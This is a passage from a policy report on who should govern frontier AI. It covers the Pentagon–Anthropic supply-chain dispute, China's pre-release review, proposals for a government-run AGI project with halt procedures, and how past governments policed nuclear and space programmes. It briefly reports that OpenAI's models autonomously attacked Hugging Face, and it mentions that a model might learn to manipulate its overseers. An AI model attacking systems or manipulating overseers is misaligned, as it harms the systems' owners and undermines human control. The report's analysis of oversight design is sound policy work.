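Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

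Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. His under secretary, Emil Michael, had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in the memo supporting the designation. The day after it was signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

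According to evidence the government did not rebut, the measures could have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. The government had threatened a far heavier penalty than any American AI safety law allows, without a hearing and within a week.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used both supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately. The 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and gives a company 60 days to file, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders in the district court in California. The table's account of the appeals ruling follows Bot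 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | District court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary"; Anthropic does not qualify | Manipulation by "any person" that could deny a product's function; no bad motive needed |
| Milder options | No sign that the department considered any | The secretary could choose a clean break |
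| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower definition, so the two decisions do not formally conflict, but the courts view the danger very differently. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In the California case, the government backed away from this claim because Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. The government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

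The appeals court found that sufficient. Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions for ever, but the same is true of every AI supplier. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had refused the contract term and criticised the department in public. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, would have limited the law to deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. She did not think it covered a contractor that honestly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

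On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November. On that date, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

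For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may use it for their other business. MeriTalk described much the same division in the spring, after the first rulings.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's case rests on democratic control, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. After an early court victory in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that authority over the military belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The practical worry was about depending on a supplier's permission during a battle, which a commander could reasonably refuse to do. According to Michael, Anthropic had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call it in real time to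 get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

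Anthropic replied that it knew better than the department where its model fails. It did not believe Claude could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to act lawfully would not protect Americans enough. Amodei acknowledged that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

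The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, WFMD reported. His statement supports the government's claim that the argument was about authority rather than any particular plan. It also makes it harder to see how the two limits would have hindered the military.

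The case for democratic control justifies choosing another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing any business with the company. The district court found that Congress, which is also elected, had given him no such power.

The technology industry also sees a threat to other companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

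The power to exclude suppliers could be used for or against AI safety. A secretary worried about unreliable AI might threaten to exclude any lab that refused outside tests. In 2026 the secretary used the power against Anthropic, which would not drop its own limits. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could make both uses easier, because it does not depend on why a supplier restricts its product. Exclusion can deprive a lab of government business, but it cannot stop the lab from selling a dangerous model to everyone else. It also did not change Anthropic's policy. The department lost access to Claude, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department.

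### China's review before release

China requires private developers to get approval before they release many AI products. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion, which includes most chatbots, have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The company tests its own model or hires someone to do it, then sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can then test the model with their own questions before they approve it.

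The review mainly checks what the model says and what went into its training data. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongdoing, such as breaches of intellectual property;
- violations of people's rights, including privacy;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

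The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. Inspectors also check what share of a random sample of the training data is acceptable. A national standard with similar requirements replaced this one in November 2025.

These rules are clear and set numerical pass marks, and the regulator can enforce them before a product reaches the public. But they mostly cover content. American labs' safety frameworks try to measure how much a model could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, but the tests these rules require do not. A separate government-backed framework discusses such dangers, and the loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary. The registration rules also exempt models that a company does not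 offer to the public in mainland China, so a lab could train a dangerous model and use it internally without review.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing's main risk is steering its labs too heavily. Researchers might leave a lab that answered mainly to officials, and the lab could fall behind even with privileged access to computers. China shows that a government can make private labs seek permission before release, but not yet that this works against catastrophic risks, because its pre-release review is not designed to find them.

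### Investor-owned labs under government rules

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes to keep advanced AI under private ownership but spread that ownership much more widely. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at a human level or above. People and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would set the safety rules. It could block a product or shut down work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards.

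In return, the host government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign investors to sell. The company could also spread its data centres over several countries to make seizure harder. Officials could still stop a dangerous release, but shareholders, courts and foreign governments could resist if officials tried to take the company over.

Bostrom says the present system already roughly resembles this model, so the Anthropic dispute is a partial test of it. The company kept its policy, and a court blocked the broadest measures in late March, about a month after Hegseth announced them. But another court upheld a narrower exclusion, and both cases could continue for years. Private ownership did protect Anthropic, but not enough to make refusal safe.

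Wide ownership could also weaken safety enforcement. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to hold shares so that they have a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. Owning shares would also give them a reason to oppose a regulator who wanted to halt a profitable release. He says some shares should ideally belong to organisations that work for the benefit of humanity, but these organisations would need enough votes to influence the company's decisions.

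Bostrom acknowledges that if AI advanced quickly from human-level to far greater abilities, any arrangement that relied entirely on ordinary regulation would "fail to keep pace with the technology". He compares the problem to a military campaign, which generals cannot run by issuing regulations. The outcome would depend more on the values and competence of whoever held the key positions at the time.

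His remedy is closer ties between company and government. Senior officials could meet the company regularly, government representatives could work inside it, or a permanent oversight board could monitor it. In the extreme case, the two could form a partnership. This would help officials act in time, but it would also give them more discretion and leave less of a public record. The courts could examine Hegseth's demands because Anthropic refused them openly and sued. If an official inside a lab quietly persuaded its managers to drop a safeguard, outsiders might never find out.

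## Would a government-run project be easier to keep safe?

The Pentagon did not own Claude, so it had to threaten Anthropic. In a government-run project, the official in charge could halt a training run with an order. As far as outsiders know, no government has run a frontier AI project, so the arguments about such projects rest on how governments behave in related work and on untried designs.

### The case for one national project

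Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a government-run project in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government-run project to build AGI and then superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). He pictured a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. He expected the labs to join more or less voluntarily, not to be seized by the army.

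His main reason is the chain of command. He thinks superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that a chief executive should not control it, just as one should not control a nuclear arsenal. Democratic governments have elections, courts and generals who are supposed to refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for centuries. He notes that the labs' governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

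A government project could also act quickly. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look unclear, just as they hear that China has stolen the model. The head of a project could decide the same day, whereas a regulator would have to gather evidence first and might then face a lawsuit.

Security matters to him almost as much. Private labs probably cannot protect their models from the best state hackers without government help, as RAND also found. A government could vet and monitor the researchers, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centres. The project would also have no investors to satisfy and no American rival about to overtake it, so it could use up part of its lead over China to solve safety problems.

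These are advantages, but a government can get some of them without running the project. Intelligence agencies could, for example, help a private lab protect its models. Secrets also leak from secure government sites, as when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic-bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

A legislature can also give a regulator the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three American proposals that would give the government this power over private labs. The most demanding, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the labs and let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halts would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congress has passed none of the three.

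Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent. He thinks it would still be better than leaving superintelligence to startups.

### What has happened since 2024

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Congress did not create one, and the labs have not merged. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical systems on its own, to change minds in Washington around 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and the government responded to the attack with a voluntary accord.

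The US government has also shown that it can stop a release without owning the model. In June 2026, it put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). So far, Aschenbrenner looks right that national security officials would get involved and wrong about the form their involvement would take, but his deadline has not passed.

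People still disagree about whether the government should go further. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) takes the opposite view and notes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) objects to the nuclear comparison.

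### When the builder is also the inspector

A private lab may have an enforcer who gains nothing from the lab's success, such as a state attorney general. In a government-run project, the same agency might write the safety rule, build the model, run the test and decide whether the result mattered. An official who found a breach would report it to people who had promised the president a working system.

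The military's current attitude to its own rules is not reassuring. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also called for removing "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

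The wording on testing could mean either faster tests or fewer. But in a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth promised a wartime approach to "people and policies" that got in the way. An engineer who wanted to delay a model might reasonably worry about being one of those people. The strategy concerns models the military buys, and a department training its own frontier model might be more careful. The board also cannot waive a rule that Congress has written into law. Still, the strategy shows how easily a department in a hurry could drop a safety framework that existed only as internal policy.

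A June 2026 presidential memorandum moved more of the checking of AI into national security agencies. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz give two former officials' views of it. The Biden administration had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. The memorandum directs the agencies to build their own capacity for testing and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use AI.

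Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as a serious attempt to make AI systems secure, tested, monitored and easy to cut off. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks it changes less than it claims. He thinks a human chain of command is the right principle, but says it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts this White House does.

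A project founded to beat a rival has a further reason to bend its rules, and that reason can persist after the rival stops being a threat. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because of that finding.

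### What secrecy takes away

Much of the evidence against private labs in this report came from journalists, watchdog groups, court filings and employees who talked. Most of these sources would be unavailable if the project were classified. Employees who might lose their jobs at a company for telling a reporter about a skipped test could go to prison for revealing the same thing about a classified project.

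The government has already kept the rules secret for a much milder scheme, its voluntary review of frontier models before release. The National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models count, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In August the White House showed the companies a draft of the wider framework but refused to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

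Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If a company knew the exact test questions, it could train a model to pass them, and a list of dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the document keeps changing. It also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who accepts that the benchmark may need to be classified but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". A government-run project could likewise publish its rules and the number of halts while keeping its test questions secret.

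Courts are a weak check on secret work. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the US Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it, because the aircraft had carried secret equipment. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the equipment. The government can still ask a judge to exclude evidence or dismiss a case on the same ground.

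Congress does only slightly better. Aschenbrenner points out that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials who run an AI project. That would help, but legislators who learn a secret may be unable to act on it. After a 2003 briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not fully evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, which he was not allowed to do. A senator who had to judge an AI safety case without expert help would have the same problem.

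*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes the Apollo programme as a better model than the Manhattan Project. Both cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and public. Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen argue that a secret, centralised project would make Americans suspicious of AI and push China into a militarised race that the United States might lose. An open project would have more outside critics, but its model's weights would be harder to protect, so it could not be as open as Apollo was.

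### A design with brakes

The most detailed plan for a safer project comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which takes no position on whether the United States should start one. It has seven features:

1. fast reporting of dangerous findings, with a channel for dissent;
2. rules for pausing work;
3. a board with binding authority;
4. separate audit and risk teams;
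5. a unit that follows rival countries and plans for crises;
6. research on how to verify a treaty;
7. limits on the use of AI to automate AI research.

Most of the enforcement comes from the first four. Technical teams would have to report regularly, perhaps every quarter. They would also have to report whenever they increased a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set amount, or whenever the model showed an ability on a fixed list. A report should be required at a much lower level of ability than a halt, so that leaders have some warning. Urgent reports could travel by a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

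The dissent channel would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A surrogate could present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal. The plan would also protect staff who reasonably believed that speaking up would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Existing law protects contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger may be impossible to prove for a model that has not yet done anything.

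The board would consist mainly of technical experts, and an act of Congress would give it the final say on whether to train a larger model or use a new one inside the project. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their advice. An audit team, possibly under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its own rules. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step. It would not manage the risks itself, so it would have less reason to play them down.

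A government project would have one advantage over private labs because it could apply a single set of limits without the risk that a less careful American company would ignore them.

### From a test result to a halt

Suppose a technician tests a partly trained model and finds that it can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon. The table shows what would happen to that result at each stage of Hastings-Woodhouse's design. The last column is an assessment of where an agency head or president could interfere.

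| Time | What should happen | How someone could override it |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | The technician asks a designated contact to stop the run, and the contact stops it | The agency head could appoint an obliging contact or loosen the limits beforehand |
| Within an hour | The technician sends written reasons to the compliance and risk teams | The agency head may control those teams' budgets, jobs and security clearances |
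| Several hours later | If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch take over | The official could press for a restart, perhaps citing secret intelligence about China |
| Days or weeks later | The developers argue that it is safe to continue, and the board votes | The president could dismiss members who object |
| After a vote against | The run stays off | The president could order staff to restart it anyway |

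The early stages look sound. Even a junior employee could stop a run, much as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A saboteur could abuse the system, but a longer pause needs approval from more senior people, so a false alarm would probably waste only a few hours of computing time.

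The later stages depend on the president. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the president could order a halt, but resuming would require a supermajority of the board. Suppose the board has five members, with no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to resume. The president's party could not restart the run alone, and any two members could block a restart. But if the president dismissed two objectors, the remaining three might approve the restart unanimously, unless the law still required four votes.

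The plan does not say who could remove board members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers perhaps the closest model for the board's powers. Auditors can be dismissed too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those for defence and energy, without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

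Congress could make an override harder by counting empty seats as votes against, requiring the project to notify several committees of every halt and restart, and cutting off money for any run the board had not approved. A president determined to continue might still ignore these rules, and the project's secrecy would make it hard for anyone to sue. The design would probably work well against careless managers but much less well against a president who wanted the model.

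Another problem, which Hastings-Woodhouse accepts, is that nobody may be able to show that a much more capable model is safe before training it. Following the plan would then mean a long delay, which a government racing China would find very hard to accept.

### Who would run it, and who would build it?

An intelligence agency or the military would have the strongest security, and the military would also have a very large budget. Either would probably judge the project by whether it gave the country an advantage in war. The law lets the defence secretary block some inspector general investigations to protect national security, as long as the secretary tells Congress. A civilian agency such as the Department of Energy could more easily employ foreign researchers and publish its rules. It would probably be safer, but the records of the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA suggest that civilian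 control guarantees little.

If a contractor built the model, the government would at least be checking someone else's work. It could withhold payment or give the next contract to another company. But the contractor would still have shareholders, so the project would lose one of the supposed advantages of being run by the government. The contractor might also escape liability. A 1988 Supreme Court decision shields military contractors from some lawsuits over design defects if the government approved the design and the contractor warned officials of the dangers it knew about. That encourages companies to disclose problems to officials, but not to the public.

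The memorandum of June 2026 also says that no company should be able to disable or substantially change an AI system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers need that assurance in battle, but the rule would also prevent a contractor that discovered a dangerous fault from shutting the model down on its own authority.

A government laboratory would have no shareholders, but its managers and inspectors might answer to the same department. It would also have to recruit people who can build AI systems. Nguyen describes national security agencies as among the largest customers of a technology they did not design and cannot replicate. If the laboratory hired hundreds of researchers from private labs, it might employ most of the country's AI safety experts, leaving few outside to check it.

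### How likely is a government-run project?

For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney surveyed six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy in 2025. They asked how likely a government-led project was to build and acquire the first AI system able to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming an American developer built that system by the end of 2035.

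The three-hour online workshop used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants made private estimates, shared their reasons under pseudonyms, looked at data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They did not have to reach a consensus, and the organisers averaged their final estimates.

The average was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal, fully informed forecaster. Those ranges averaged 11% to 61%.

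| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |
| All government-led forms | 34% |

Private companies would probably do much of the work in the consortium, contractor and compulsion cases, which make up 26 of the 34 percentage points. A project led by Washington would therefore probably still involve companies with shareholders. Participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if a government-led project succeeded. Multiplying the two averages, 34% and 46%, gives roughly a 16% chance that such an agency would control the first system of this kind.

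Only eleven people took part, and the discussion hardly changed their minds. The evidence from past innovations was also inconclusive, since the government led 78% of the very large projects on the list but only 23% of the earlier AI developments. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a much lower figure at the time, a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", though that is a different question.

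These forecasts date from 2025, and the events of 2026 probably make a government-led project somewhat less likely. Four participants expected the US government to prefer a supporting role, and it has since found ways to delay a private lab's release without building anything itself. Four also thought the government might move too slowly if the technology arrived within a few years, and AI research has since sped up. A military breakthrough by China could quickly change this outlook, and five of the eleven participants said it would make the government more likely to compel a company to build the system.

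## How well have governments policed their own dangerous work?

Governments have long run power stations, waterworks, weapons plants and spacecraft, and have had to enforce safety rules on their own operations. The best statistical evidence on how well this works comes from American clean-air and drinking-water laws, which apply the same standards to public agencies and private companies.

### Public and private compliance

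In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro compared 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The study used regression to estimate how much ownership mattered after accounting for a facility's size, its past violations and penalties, local incomes and demographics, the state and the year.

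| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious ("high-priority") clean-air breach | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water: monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air breach | 1% less likely | No |
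| Fine after a clean-air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility in breach | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean-air rule in a typical year, so "9% more likely" means a difference of roughly one percentage point. The widest gap in violations was in monitoring, such as failing to take water samples on time or to report a problem to the public. A polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility, but a missed sample is usually management's fault, and it also makes other breaches harder to detect.

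The evidence on penalties is weaker. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap in formal enforcement between public and private water utilities still matters because their data include nearly every large utility. That coverage shows the gap existed in those years, but not that public ownership caused it. When they extended the clean-air comparison to all kinds of large polluters, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

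Their explanation is mostly political. A town that needs new equipment may have to persuade voters to accept higher charges, while a company can often pass the cost on to its customers. A fine on a public agency takes money from the people the regulator is meant to protect, and the regulator can't close a town's only waterworks. Agencies also have allies who can change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and Congress then exempted the dam. In Becker's terms, an agency is less likely to pay a penalty and suffers less when it does.

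Other research on drinking water partly supports Konisky and Teodoro's findings. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference to compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro think the underlying results are broadly consistent with their own. In 2018 Maura Allaire, Haowei Wu and Upmanu Lall studied 17,900 water systems over 34 years and found that private ones were less likely to commit health violations.

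A local utility is a poor model for a national AI project. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants in the study's sample, and the federal government owned only 15 plants. A project with the president's support would have less trouble paying for safeguards than a small town would. But it would also have more powerful allies, its regulator might not have clearance to see everything, and inspectors would have no measure of danger as reliable as a test for arsenic. The study also counts routine violations, which may not predict disasters. Its findings give some reason to expect worse compliance from a public project than from a private one, but the gap could be much larger or smaller.

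In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal wrote that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." They suggested that people who wanted more regulation might do better to leave the work in private hands. A less drastic answer is to design the public regulator better. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as alternatives to privatisation.

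### One agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to license the plants as safe. The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1965 the commission shelved a study suggesting that the worst reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, and did not release the papers until 1973.

At the US Atomic Energy Commission, the division that developed new reactors also controlled most of the money for safety research, so the licensing staff had to ask it for experiments. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water did not reach a model reactor core the way it was expected to. The commission issued interim rules on emergency cooling and kept licensing plants. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from government laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were good enough. The commission tightened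 them at the end of 1973.

The Atomic Energy Commission's own experts had detected the problem, but the commission had promised the country more reactors, so its judgment of their evidence was not independent. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Another agency took over the development work.

Most of the staff who had regulated reactors at the old commission moved to the NRC. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the agency. But the separation eventually produced a regulator that could stand up to a government operator. TVA had escaped the endangered-species law by going to Congress, but after it shut down all five of its working reactors over safety problems in 1985, it could not restart any of them without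 the NRC's approval. The first restarted in 1988.

### A board that can only recommend

The 1974 reform left nuclear weapons plants outside the NRC's control. The Department of Energy inherited them, and it still writes most of their nuclear safety rules, checks whether its contractors comply and decides when to stop work. By the late 1980s the sites had serious safety and pollution problems, including the contamination at Fernald that led Ohio to sue.

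Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five members, no more than three of them from one party. The board's staff can inspect the sites and read their records. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation the board makes and produce a plan for carrying out those accepted. The board can report a severe and imminent danger to the president. It cannot fine anyone or shut a plant, so it has much less power than the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government AI project.

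The board has still changed a good deal. In 1994 it warned that plutonium and other materials left over when weapons production stopped were becoming unstable in their tanks and containers. The department agreed to treat and repackage them, and over the following years it did so for most of the material, though often late. A 1995 recommendation from the board led the department to adopt a common system of safety management across its sites. An adviser with access and expertise can evidently achieve a lot when the department is willing to listen.

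The board can do little when the department is unwilling to act. In 2019 the energy secretary rejected the board's recommendation about the danger to workers from a severe accident at a tritium plant in South Carolina, arguing that the department was already addressing it. In 2018 the department had issued an order restricting the board's access to some facilities and documents. The board objected, Congress strengthened its legal right of access in December 2019, and the department rewrote the order. Access is therefore safer when a statute guarantees it, though it may still need defending.

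The gap in oversight at the weapons sites is that the people responsible for production hold the power to stop work. In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos put eight plutonium rods side by side for a photograph, close enough to risk a nuclear chain reaction. The board's staff later found serious weaknesses in how the plant prevented such accidents, but could not halt the work. The laboratory's director halted it in June 2013, almost two years after the photograph.

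### Safety staff who depended on the programme

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold because rubber seals might fail. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the argument.

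The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion about whether to launch. At two of the main NASA centres, safety staff reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. People close to the hardware had detected the danger, but their warning did not reach anyone who was both independent and able to stop the launch. NASA later created a safety office at headquarters that reported to the head of the agency. Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, gave up $10 million in fees, a small penalty for a company with a large government contract.

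In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue them. Investigators found that the headquarters office had little control over safety staff elsewhere, who still relied on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The 1986 reform had reorganised safety oversight but done less to change who paid and promoted the safety staff.

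The investigators wanted an independent technical authority with its own budget and the sole power to waive safety requirements. NASA set one up, and later gave its engineers and safety staff a separate channel for appeals. The chief engineer and the chief safety officer recorded votes against a July 2006 launch because foam might come loose again. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight was safe, and NASA flew the shuttle until 2011 without losing another crew.

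This was still an improvement on 1986, because the person who took the risk knew about the objections and had to answer for ignoring them. But the safety staff still could not veto the decision. A president who wanted an AI model could overrule its testers in much the same way, and the public might not learn about their votes.

### A government programme that worked

The same investigators pointed to the US Navy as a better example. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, oversees the design, construction and operation of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The programme reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. Naval Reactors inspects the reactors it builds and needs no licence from the NRC, so its record is evidence that a builder can sometimes inspect its own work well.

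Several features seem to help:

- The director serves for eight years, twice the length of a presidential term, and is a four-star admiral who usually retires afterwards. That leaves less reason to please anyone for the sake of the next job.
- The office keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, and they report directly to headquarters.
- Examiners regularly test crews, and a crew that fails may not operate its reactor until it has corrected the problem.
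- The Navy has a strong interest in safety, because a serious accident could close foreign ports to its ships.

Military discipline alone does not explain the record, because the US Army also ran small reactors, and one exploded in Idaho in 1961, killing three operators.

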